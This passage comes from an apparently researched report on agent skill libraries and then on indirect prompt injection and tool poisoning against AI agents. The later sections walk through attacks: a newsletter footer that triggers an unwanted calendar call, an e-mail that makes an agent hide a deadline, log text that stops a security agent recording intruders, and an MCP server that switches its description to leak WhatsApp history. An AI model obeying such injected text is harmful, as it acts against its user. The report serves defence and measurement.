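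Search looks more effective in Zheng and colleagues' tests with working agents. Four models in Claude Code solved 14.9% of the 75 tasks without skills and 32.7% with the correct ones. When SkillRouter supplied only its top result, they solved 27.6%, achieving about 71% of the possible gain. Supplying ten results gave almost the same score, 27.8%. The same calculation for Liu and colleagues' study, with free choice among the curated skills as the upper limit, shows that search preserved 30% of the gain for Claude, 56% for Qwen and 68% for Kimi. In all these tests, the collection contained skills that people had matched to the task. A registry may have no suitable skill, in which case better search would not help.

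### Rewriting skills for the task

An agent can try to adapt the skills it retrieves. In the method Liu and colleagues tested, the agent reads the task and all the retrieved skills, makes a trial attempt, and judges how well it went without access to the verifier. It then writes new skills that keep the useful parts of the old ones, correct errors and add what it learned. The agent uses these new skills in its scored attempt.

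One task required splitting a neural network's computation across several processors. Claude retrieved two relevant skills but opened only one, which did not cover how to pass gradients (the signals used in training) between processors. Its solution failed when run on more than one processor. A rewritten skill combined the relevant parts of both, and with it Claude's solution passed every test.

The table shows pass rates with retrieved skills before and after rewriting. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks that were not designed around skills.

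| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Kimi K2.5 (%) | Qwen3.5-397B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, curated skills in the collection | 40.1 → 48.2 | 33.5 → 26.7 | 26.7 → 30.8 |
| SkillsBench, curated skills removed | 38.4 → 37.9 | 19.8 → 23.1 | 19.7 → 21.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.4 → 65.5 | 50.6 → 56.2 | 44.2 → 49.1 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how well the retrieved skills covered each task, which a judge model rated from 1 to 5. The average rating was between 3.8 and 4.1 in the first and third rows, where rewriting mostly helped, and between 3.3 and 3.5 in the second, where it did little. In the second row, rewriting made Claude open a skill in 61% of runs instead of 16%, but its pass rate did not improve. Reading more skills does not help an agent if they lack what the task requires. Good coverage did not guarantee success either, since Kimi dropped nearly seven points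 in the first row.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude solved 57.7% of tasks without skills and 65.5% with retrieval and rewriting, a gain of 7.8 points. This is the study's best evidence that a public library can help with ordinary tasks. However, the rewriting agent also had a practice attempt at the same task, and its notes from that attempt might have helped without any library. The comparison needs another condition in which the agent practises and takes notes but retrieves nothing.

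Rewriting also requires an extra attempt at each task. Improving each skill in advance, without knowing the task, avoids this. It raised Claude's score by about two points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and in the first SkillsBench setting, but lowered it by one point in the second. Qwen gained 4.9 points in the second setting, more than from rewriting for the task, so knowing the task is not always an advantage.

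### Organising a library and planning the work

AgentSkillOS, a system by Li, Mu and colleagues, arranges skills in a tree instead of a flat list. A language model sorts them into categories such as data processing and content creation, then divides each category until the groups are small. For a new task, the model works down the tree, collects candidates and keeps at most eight. It then plans which skill to use for each part of the task and in what order.

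The researchers tested this on 30 tasks, such as making an animated calculus lesson, with libraries of 200, 1,000 and 200,000 skills. A judge model compared the work of two systems at a time, seeing each pair in both orders. From the results the researchers estimated a strength β for each system with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(i beats j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

The strengths were rescaled so that the best system for each library size scores 100 and the worst scores 0. With 200,000 skills, the three versions of AgentSkillOS scored 56 to 100, Claude Code with the whole library scored 17.2, and Claude Code without skills scored 0. A score of 0 means last place, not that every task failed, and scores can't be compared across library sizes.

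Much of AgentSkillOS's advantage comes from planning, since it still clearly beat Claude Code when Claude Code had exactly the right skills for each task. It also performed almost as well as a version of itself that was given the right skills, which suggests that the tree finds suitable ones. This is weaker evidence for the largest library, because the tree held only the 10,000 most-installed skills and the system used an ordinary search by meaning for the other 190,000. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because the test used only 30 tasks and a single judge model.

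### How to present a retrieved skill

Once a system has found a skill, it must decide how much of it to show the agent. Ren and colleagues varied only the form of the retrieved skills. A hint is a short reminder, a workflow lists the steps in order, and a compressed version states when the skill applies, what to do, what to expect and what could go wrong. The table gives average rewards on 94 SkillsBench tasks, with eight skills retrieved from a library of 1,000.

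| Form | Tokens | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 0 | 27.4 | 22.6 | 17.2 |
| Hint | 130 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 15.6 |
| Compressed | 550 | 32.2 | 26.2 | 18.1 |
| Workflow | 2,900 | 29.6 | 24.4 | 16.2 |
| Full text | 9,000 | 31.8 | 24.8 | 16.4 |

The compressed version did best with all three models, and did so again when a different search method chose the skills. It beat the full text by less than two points each time, too little to show that it is better on so few tasks. The clearer benefit is that it did at least as well with about a sixteenth of the tokens. However, when people checked 60 compressed versions, they found three that left out information the task needed.

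No form was best everywhere. On ALFWorld, the text game about household tasks, hints did best with the same search method. Ren and colleagues estimate that choosing the ideal form for each task would raise MiniMax's success rate there from 75.0% to 92.9%. This estimate is too optimistic because it takes the best of several runs for each task after the fact. As with pass@k, some of those runs succeed by luck and would do so even if the form made no difference. When a model they trained chose the form in advance, the success rate was 78.6%.

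## Can agents write and maintain their own skills?

When a library has no suitable skill, an agent can write one. Self-generated skills tend to help when the agent can test them against a reliable check and correct them. When agents wrote skills in advance and used them untested, their pass rates on SkillsBench fell by 8 to 12 points.

### Voyager

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an early agent of this kind. It plays Minecraft in a loop:

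1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's inventory, surroundings and past successes, such as making a stone shovel.
2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task. The prompt includes stored programs that might help.
3. The harness runs the program in the game and returns any programming errors and messages from the game, for instance that two planks are missing.
4. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the agent has completed the task and, if it hasn't, suggests what to change. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
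5. If the program passes, the harness stores it under an embedding of a short description. For a new task, it compares the embedding of a rough plan with the stored ones and retrieves the five closest programs.

Voyager's new programs can call old ones, so the agent builds complicated skills from simple ones without changing GPT-4's weights. It found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison.

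Wang and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Without the check in step 4, the agent found 73% fewer items. Proposing tasks in random order reduced the number by 93%. Without the skill library, progress levelled off in the later stages. The library also helped in a new Minecraft world, where the agent needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds for each of four unfamiliar tasks, compared with 26 to 36 without it, over three attempts per task. The check can be wrong, since a model makes it. In one case, it did not recognise that spider string in the inventory meant the agent had beaten a spider.

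Minecraft gives an agent quick feedback and lets it try again easily. Later systems work on office, research and software tasks, where a failed attempt is harder to interpret. They mostly store written instructions instead of code, and many keep revising a skill after storing it.

### Four ways to make a skill

The simplest method is for the agent to write a skill before attempting the task. Anthropic's skill-creator, which is itself a skill, guides an agent through this, from analysing the task to checking the finished file.

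An agent can also derive a skill from finished runs. Trace2Skill, by Ding and colleagues, proposes changes based on both successful and failed runs, then merges the changes into a single file without duplicates or conflicts. Comparing several runs helps separate the steps that contributed to a success from those that merely preceded it.

A third method is to test a skill and revise it. The agent attempts a task with the skill, a model works out what went wrong and rewrites the skill, and the agent tries again. One such system, CoEvoSkills, adds a model that stands in for the verifier, so the agent can discard weak versions before submitting one to the real verifier.

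Reinforcement learning can train a model to write and use skills. In D2Skill, the model attempts a task with and without the retrieved skills, and the difference in success rates helps determine the reward. Ding and colleagues point out that such training makes it hard to tell whether the skills or the model improved. One way to find out would be to give the resulting skills to the untrained model. They also warn that results for different methods aren't comparable, because each study uses its own tasks and models.

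### Untested skills on SkillsBench

Li and colleagues tested the first method on SkillsBench. In one session, an agent with skill-creator read the task and inspected its environment. They told it to write skills without solving the task. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Model and harness | No skills (%) | Self-generated (%) | Change (pp) | Curated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
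| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | −8.1 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | −11.3 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | −11.5 | 60.8 |

These figures come from the version of the paper with 87 tasks. The first version, which used different tasks and models, reported an average loss of only 1.3 points. Missing runs could account for a little of the current loss. The self-generated condition lacks three of 261 runs each for Claude and GPT-5.5, and eight for Gemini. If the missing runs count as failures, they would lower the scores by up to 1.1 points for Claude and GPT-5.5 and 3.1 points for Gemini.

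Li and colleagues examined a small number of runs, most of them chosen because the conditions differed sharply, and found three causes:

- **The agent never opened the skills.** In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, it did not list, read or mention them.
- **Writing skills displaced work on the task.** The Claude Code runs wrote the skill and solved the task in the same sandbox, within one trial. On a task about converting a 3D model, the skill-writing agent produced a correct file but left it in a temporary folder, as its instructions forbade solving the task. The trial ended before the second agent had delivered anything.
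- **The skills contained confident errors.** For a task about calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan, the skill stated that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a script that converted them. The agent ran the script without questioning it, and its answer was wrong by a factor of 1,000.

These causes don't fully explain the results. A skill that the agent never opens should leave the pass rate unchanged. With Codex and Gemini CLI, agents wrote the skills in separate sessions, so writing them could not take time away from the task. Errors in the skills are therefore the main candidate for the two largest losses, but the scan example is weak evidence for this explanation, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the verifier to accept the millimetre reading too.

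Still, the loss for GPT-5.5 is probably real, because a second team found one of similar size. In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also had GPT-5.5 write skills for the 87 tasks in advance. In Codex, it solved 44.8% of the tasks without skills and an average of 35.9% with them over five further runs. The losses were smaller for Claude Opus 4.8 (36.8% to 34.0%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (40.2% to 35.4%). The figures without skills come from single runs, so these smaller losses could be due to chance.

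### Revising a skill one instruction at a time

Tan and colleagues used these untested skills as the starting point for SkillPlumber, a system that revises skills after failed runs. A run can fail because an instruction is wrong, which calls for a correction, or because the agent ignored a good instruction, which calls for clearer wording. The verifier's verdict doesn't distinguish between the two.

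SkillPlumber separates the two with a version of code coverage, a record of which lines of a program a test has run. A judge model reads the record of the agent's run and gives each instruction in the skill one of three labels:

- *follow*: the situation arose and the agent complied
- *not-follow*: the situation arose and the agent did something else
- *not covered*: the situation never arose

For example, a skill tells the agent to total some orders in US dollars and subtract any refunds. All the orders are in euros, so the agent decides it doesn't need to convert them and reports a total in euros. The judge labels the dollar instruction *not-follow* and the refund instruction *not covered*, since there were no refunds.

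For each task, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The model writes an initial skill, S₀, from the task description. An agent attempts the task with it, and the process ends if the verifier accepts the result.
2. After a failure, the judge labels every instruction without access to the verifier's feedback.
3. An analysis agent, which remembers all earlier revisions for this task, investigates. For a *not-follow* label, it asks whether following the instruction would have helped and why the agent didn't. For *follow*, it asks whether the instruction is wrong, and for *not covered*, whether it matters for this task. It also looks for missing guidance.
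4. The analysis agent either gives up or submits a revised skill, with a hypothesis about the failure and a prediction of what the change will do. In the example, the new instruction requires dollars even if all orders share one currency.
5. A fresh agent, which receives only the task and the revised skill, tries again. If it fails, the process returns to step 2, and the analysis agent first compares its prediction with what happened. The limit is five revisions.

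After every three tasks, another model adds general lessons about diagnosing failures to a shared library, which the analysis agent can consult.

Tan and colleagues tested this on 207 tasks: all 87 from SkillsBench, 50 from SkillLearnBench and 70 hard ones from SWE-Skills-Bench. The baselines included two other revision systems, SkillRevise and CoEvoSkills. The table shows how many tasks each method solved.

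| Method | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 88 | 85 | 73 |
| Initial skill | 90 | 90 | 71 |
| SkillRevise | 124 | 128 | 105 |
| CoEvoSkills | 123 | not run | not run |
| SkillPlumber | 143 | 146 | 134 |

SkillPlumber solved 26 to 30 percentage points more of the tasks than the initial skill, but the evaluation did not separate training tasks from test tasks. Each system revises a skill using the verifier's result on a task, and a later pass on that same task counts as success. The gains therefore measure how well a system repairs a skill for a known task, and the repaired skill might not help with other tasks.

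Luck also raises the scores. Revision stops once a task passes, so a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, as in pass@k. On SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 solved 35 tasks on its first run with the initial skills and 51 when given five more attempts with the same skills. Repetition alone added 16 tasks, two thirds of the 24 that SkillPlumber added.

Tan and colleagues addressed this by running the finished skills three more times on the 52 SkillsBench tasks that GPT-5.5 had initially failed. On average, agents solved 22.0 of these tasks per run with SkillPlumber's skills, 13.0 with those from CoEvoSkills, 7.3 with those from SkillRevise and 7.0 with the initial skills. This is the best evidence that revision improved the skills. CoEvoSkills ran without the background documents that its developers supply for each task, so it might do better with them.

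It is less certain how much of the gain comes from coverage. SkillPlumber repaired 24 of the 52 tasks with the labels and 19 without them, and in the repeat runs its lead was 5.0 tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.7. The labels did direct the editing. In the first round, the analysis agent changed 52% of the lines the agent had not followed if the labels were visible to it, and 25% if they weren't. Removing the shared library of lessons reduced the number of repaired tasks by only one.

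### Why other studies found gains

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that skills written by agents helped considerably, even without tests. The benchmark has 20 tasks, 17 of them adapted from SkillsBench, with 100 variants in total. Six models each wrote skills after seeing one variant of a task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the skills on all the variants. The table averages the results over the six models.

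| Source of the skills | Tasks solved (%) | Skills used (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 10.2 | – |
| Written in one pass | 30.4 | 71.0 |
| Revised once by the agent after its own attempt | 31.1 | 66.9 |
| Revised with a teacher's help | 27.5 | 60.2 |
| Written with skill-creator | 27.3 | 84.5 |
| Written by people | 74.5 | 87.7 |

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference from SkillsBench. Zhong and colleagues kept only variants that an agent without skills failed at least half the time. With a baseline of 10%, bad skills can lower the score by at most 10 points, whereas the agents on SkillsBench started at 36% to 47%, so their scores could fall much further. The results by category fit this explanation. Gains were large in categories with a baseline near zero, such as office documents and scheduling. In the two categories with the highest baselines, information retrieval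 and utilities, the skills changed little or lowered the score, although those categories contain only two tasks each.

Agents also used most of the skills they received, unlike the Codex and Gemini CLI agents in Li and colleagues' audit. But nearly all of these skills contained only prose, while about a third of the human-written skills included scripts.

Feedback from outside the agent can help it improve its skills. Zhong and colleagues extended revision to four rounds on three office tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the agent relied on reviewing its own attempts, accuracy rose once and then fell sharply. Accuracy kept rising when the agent could question a teacher model that had read the human-written skills. They conclude that external feedback drives improvement, but their main results support this only weakly, since skills revised with the teacher's help did worse on average than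 skills written in one pass. SkillPlumber's repeat runs are stronger evidence that feedback helps, though only on the tasks that supplied it.

Skills also work better when later tasks resemble the one they came from. SkillLearnBench's task variants change the data but keep the procedure, and skills worked about as well on new variants as on the one their author had seen. In an extreme case on SkillsBench, an agent wrote a skill for repairing an unstable web page while it had access to that page. The skill named the faulty components and every page element the verifier checks. Claude Code passed with this skill and failed with the curated one, but the skill would be of little use on another page.

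*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents gain from saving skills when the work is repetitive. Each of its 126 tasks requires the same steps for three to five items, such as analysing five code repositories. An agent can work out the steps with ordinary tools, save them as a program and run it on the remaining items. The system rejects programs that have syntax errors or whose output is mostly zeros or missing values. With saved skills, GPT-5.2 solved 114 tasks instead of 109, a difference that could be chance. On tasks it solved both with and without them, its average token use fell from 1.23 million to 0.26 million. Saved skills therefore greatly reduced token use but added little, if anything, to what the model could do. Skills that call other skills were less reliable, because an error in one spreads to those that depend on it.

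### Keeping skills correct

A skill that was correct when the agent stored it can go stale. If the bank in the invoice example renames a column in its export, `match.py` stops with an error, which the agent can notice and repair. If the office stops accepting foreign payments that arrive 15 euros short, the skill keeps marking such invoices as paid without raising an error. Facts probably go stale faster than instructions for using a tool. When Kamiński and colleagues repeated tool calls, they found changed data far more often than changed interfaces. A skill that points the agent to the current rule will therefore tend to last longer than one that contains the rule.

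A skill can also become less useful when a different model uses it. On the 52 SkillsBench tasks that GPT-5.5 had first failed, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 17 using skills that SkillPlumber had revised with GPT-5.5, and 26 using skills revised with Opus itself.

An agent may also learn the wrong lesson from a few runs. One successful run is weak evidence that a skill works. When Tan and colleagues reran the tasks that SkillRevise had repaired, its skills passed only 41% on average, compared with 86% for SkillPlumber's. More examples don't necessarily help. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 three variants of an office task instead of one before it wrote a skill, the pass rate fell from 57% to 23%. They suggest that the model dropped useful details to make the skill fit every example.

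As a library grows, its entries overlap and contradict one another. An agent might store one skill that accepts payments 15 euros short and later another that requires exact amounts, then follow whichever it retrieves. Ding and colleagues describe systems that address this by merging similar skills or mapping how they relate. Individual skills also tend to get longer. None of SkillPlumber's 174 revisions on the 52 SkillsBench tasks made a skill shorter.

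One safeguard is to keep a few tasks with known answers and repeat them whenever the skill, the model or an outside service changes. For the invoice skill, these could be two past months with the correct status of every invoice. The agent should run each test several times, since a single pass may be luck, and the tests should include some cases that weren't used to write the skill. If a new version does worse, the office can restore the old one if it kept a copy. SkillPlumber keeps every version of a skill while revising it, so that the analysis agent can undo a change that didn't work. Stored versions also make it easier to remove a skill that an attacker has planted in the library. It is unknown how well such upkeep works over months, because Ding and colleagues, whose survey runs to May 2026, found no benchmark that follows skills through repeated rounds of feedback.

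## How can a tool's description or output make an agent act against its user?

An agent's model receives the user's request, the descriptions of its tools and their output in one context window. If a stranger's text in a description or output reads like an instruction, the model may carry it out with the user's tools. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. In 2026 tests, the most resistant models followed such instructions in well under 1% of attempts in most settings. But attackers can try many times, and one malicious web page can reach every agent that opens it.

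### One stream of text

A harness labels each part of the context window as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. The model has no separate input for instructions, so these labels are tokens like the rest, and the model has learned how to treat them only through training.

In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Gilles Walbrou of the security company DataDome compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the input can't become a command. Language models offer no such separation, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully solve prompt injection within the model, according to SuperAlign.

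*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that MCP partly separates data from instructions, because the model calls operations with defined parameters, and that skill files have no such boundary. But tool descriptions are free text, and so is much of what tools return, such as e-mails and web pages.

### From a newsletter to an unwanted tool call

Suppose the office manager asks the agent to summarise the morning's e-mail. The agent can read messages and add calendar entries. One message is a newsletter from a trade magazine, which asks in the footer that any AI assistant add its next webinar to the reader's calendar.

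1. The harness puts the manager's request and the tool definitions into the context window.
2. The model calls the e-mail tool, and the harness adds the text of every message, including the footer.
3. The model chooses its next action on the basis of everything in the window. The footer is addressed to it, and it has a calendar tool.
4. The model emits a calendar call. The call fits the schema, so the harness runs it.
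5. The model writes its summary, which may not mention the webinar.

All the software worked as designed, but the agent did what the magazine wanted. If the harness had asked for confirmation, the manager would have seen an ordinary calendar entry and might have approved it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a fake marketing e-mail makes an agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user then misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect the agent.

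The model can't avoid this by ignoring every instruction in a tool result, because users sometimes want it to follow one. The manager might say, "Do what Anna asks in her e-mail." AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses to test a defence, includes such helpful instructions from third parties.

### What an attacker needs

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs three things together:

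- private data that the agent can read
- untrusted content that the agent also reads
- a way for the agent to send data out

If the newsletter's footer asked for the bank export instead, the theft would succeed only if the agent could access the export, read the footer and send data to the outside world. An agent that reads only the manager's own files would never see the footer. The ability to send data out is easy to overlook, because an agent that can load web pages already sends requests to other people's computers. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that became public in 2025, showed that a hidden instruction in an e-mail was a practical way to attack an office assistant.

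An agent can also do damage without sending data out. The agent that hid the contract deadline only had to read an untrusted message and have a tool that could change the mailbox. Clubic also relays an account from Adrien Merveille, of the security company Check Point, about a firm that used agents to search its security logs for attacks. Intruders put an instruction into the text that their web requests left in the logs, and the agent stopped recording their activity. This is one vendor's anecdote about an unnamed company, but it shows that blocking outgoing data does not protect an agent whose other tools can do harm.

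### Poisoned descriptions and changed descriptions

The newsletter's instruction arrived in a tool's output. In tool poisoning, the attacker puts the instruction in a tool's description or other metadata. The model reads it as soon as the harness loads the tool list, so the poisoned tool never has to run. For example, the description of a supposed clock tool could include instructions for how the agent should use its e-mail tool. The attacker must first get a malicious server connected to the agent, which is harder than sending an e-mail.

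Reviewing tool descriptions before connecting a server helps only if they stay the same. MCP allows the tool list to change, so a server can present a harmless description for approval and replace it later. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an April 2025 demonstration of this by the security company Invariant Labs. Its server offered a random fact of the day and ran beside a legitimate WhatsApp server. It later switched to a description that made the agent send the user's message history to a stranger through the WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved.

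A harness can guard against such a switch by storing the approved definition and asking for approval again when it changes, but this doesn't protect against a server that is malicious from the start. In a study by the security company Ox Security, 82% of malicious MCP servers were already malicious in the first version the company saw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. The study began in July 2026, so the 82% includes any server that turned malicious before then, and the study excludes any that has yet to turn. A server can also leave its description unchanged and put instructions in its results.

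### Tool poisoning on real MCP servers

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) provide the best measurement of tool poisoning in *MCPTox*. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and used language models to help write 1,348 test cases. Each case pairs an ordinary request with a poisoned tool description, which sits in the system prompt beside the server's real tools. The attack success rate is the share of valid responses in which the model calls a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious action.

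| Model | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| o1-mini | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 23.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3 |
| Mistral | 8.3 |
| Average of all 20 settings | 36.5 |

Models rarely recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the description, but in 18.9% of failures the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count these calls as failed attacks because they aren't stealthy. The calls are still unsafe, and the success rates therefore understate how often the descriptions influenced the models.

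Attacks worked best when they changed one detail of a call the user had asked for, such as the recipient of a message. These succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. Attacks that made the agent call an unrelated tool succeeded in 36.7% of cases when the user asked for the poisoned tool's supposed function, and in 26.7% when the poisoned tool was disguised as a background process. A changed detail is harder to notice because the user did ask for the call.

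Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their evidence on reasoning is strong, since switching it on raised the rate by 22 to 35 points for each of the four Qwen3 models. Their evidence on size is weaker because, with reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter model had a lower rate than the 8-billion model, and the largest had a lower rate than the 32-billion model.

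Later results on injected tool outputs also show no consistent effect of reasoning. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning and 35% without. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that reasoning lowered the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in web browsing.

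MCPTox covers only models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. But a model's resistance to injected tool outputs doesn't prove that it resists poisoned descriptions. When Wang and colleagues moved attacks written for tool outputs into tool descriptions, the success rate against Qwen3-8B with reasoning was 0.1%, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. They suggest that a tool result stands out because it is the newest text in the context window, whereas a description is one of many. The Opus 5 card defines prompt injection as an instruction hidden in tool results, so the low attack success rates it reports are weak evidence of resistance to poisoned descriptions.

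### How to score an attack

A test of injected outputs needs at least three numbers:

- attack success rate = attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted / all attempts
- usefulness without an attack = user tasks solved / user tasks, with no injected text present
- usefulness under attack = attacked runs in which the agent solves the user's task and ignores the attacker's / all attacked runs

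The attack success rate is misleading on its own, because an agent that crashes at once scores zero. The same agent would also pass a test in which the right outcome is an unchanged database. A defence is worth having if it lowers the attack success rate and keeps the other two numbers high.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made this kind of test standard. It began with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. Its agents work with simulated e-mail, bank accounts, travel bookings and a Slack workspace. The attacker's text sits where a stranger's text would normally appear, such as in the body of an e-mail. A program then checks the final state, for instance whether money has moved. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adds that AgentDojo gives the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request too. This matters because an agent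 that can't make a bank transfer for its user can't make one for an attacker either, so its low attack success rate would reflect a lack of ability.

The choice of denominator can change an attack success rate severalfold. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. After removing duplicates, they counted 271,588 attempts. Participants submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, the criterion for success was stricter than AgentDojo's because the agent had to conceal the attack in its final answer as well as carry out the harmful action.

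### Attack success rates in 2026

In that competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools (4.8%), followed by agents operating a graphical interface (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Attackers could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Few real attackers know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as upper bounds for single-turn attacks.

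A successor to that test uses 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the researchers chose because they worked on several models. Anthropic ran it on its own models and on competitors' and reported the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9 |
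| Muse Spark | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9 |

OpenAI's own tests ranked its three models in the opposite order. Luna did best, with an average attack success rate of 2.94%, against 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The two companies used different attacks, and a model's rank evidently depends on the attacks used. The large gap between Claude and GPT models in Anthropic's table is therefore weaker evidence about attacks in general than about the attacks Anthropic used.

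Newer Claude models continue the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test included. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests less often than the other models tested. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 is less resistant to injection than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it operates a graphical interface.

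The setting an agent works in can affect whether an attack succeeds more than the choice of model does. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface with reasoning on, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat.

### What repeated attempts add up to

The formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, also gives an attacker's chance of at least one success in k independent attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

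Real attempts aren't independent. The table compares the formula with measured rates, including Claude Opus 4.5 rates from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | One attempt (%) | Attempts | Formula (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 10 | 38.2 | 33.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 100 | 99.2 | 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8 | 200 | nearly 100 | 78.6 |
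| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 15 | 37.6 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 15 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The formula overestimates every time because scenarios differ in difficulty. Attacks hardly ever succeed in some scenarios, even with more attempts, but succeed repeatedly in others. In Anthropic's coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 with reasoning, and 0.56% succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one successful attack, but only 13 did. An agent with a low average attack success rate can therefore still be quite easy to hijack in a few situations.

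Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. If 10,000 agents read the same malicious page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, an average of 20 will obey, whether or not the attempts are independent. The 0.2% comes from attacks that people tailored to known scenarios, so an attacker who knows nothing about the agents reading a page would probably succeed less often.

### Training models to rank sources

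One defence is to train the model to give some sources more authority than others. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described an "instruction hierarchy" in which the system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user and then text from tools. Developers train the model on tasks where instructions from different levels conflict, and reward it for following the higher-ranking one. In the newsletter example, the model would earn a reward only if it summarised the e-mail without adding the webinar. The training data also needs cases in which the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a message, or the model may learn to distrust everything it reads.

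Microsoft's spotlighting isolates untrusted input for the model, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

A developer would have to test the same model with and without this training to measure its effect. Comparisons between models are less exact but suggest training matters a great deal. The table gives attack success rates per attempt, with reasoning on and no extra safeguards.

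| Setting | Claude Opus 4.8 (%) | Claude Opus 5 (%) | Claude Sonnet 5 (%) | Claude Mythos 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Graphical interface | 7.14 | 0.54 | 2.25 | 0.82 |
| Web browsing | 31.5 | 3.70 | 0.93 | 29.7 |

General ability can't explain this pattern, because Mythos 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5 but was about thirty times as easy to hijack while browsing. Dziemian and colleagues also found that a model's family and training recipe predicted its resistance to hijacking better than its score on a science test did.

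Such training doesn't always work well. Meta trained SecAlign 70B specifically to resist injection, but in the competition it and the other open-weight models were generally easier to attack than the Claude and GPT models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may be mostly one attack repeated.

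The number of lost tasks is harder to establish, because Anthropic's injection tables give attack success rates without the corresponding task completion rates. A model that had become too cautious to act on Anna's e-mail would score just as well in them.

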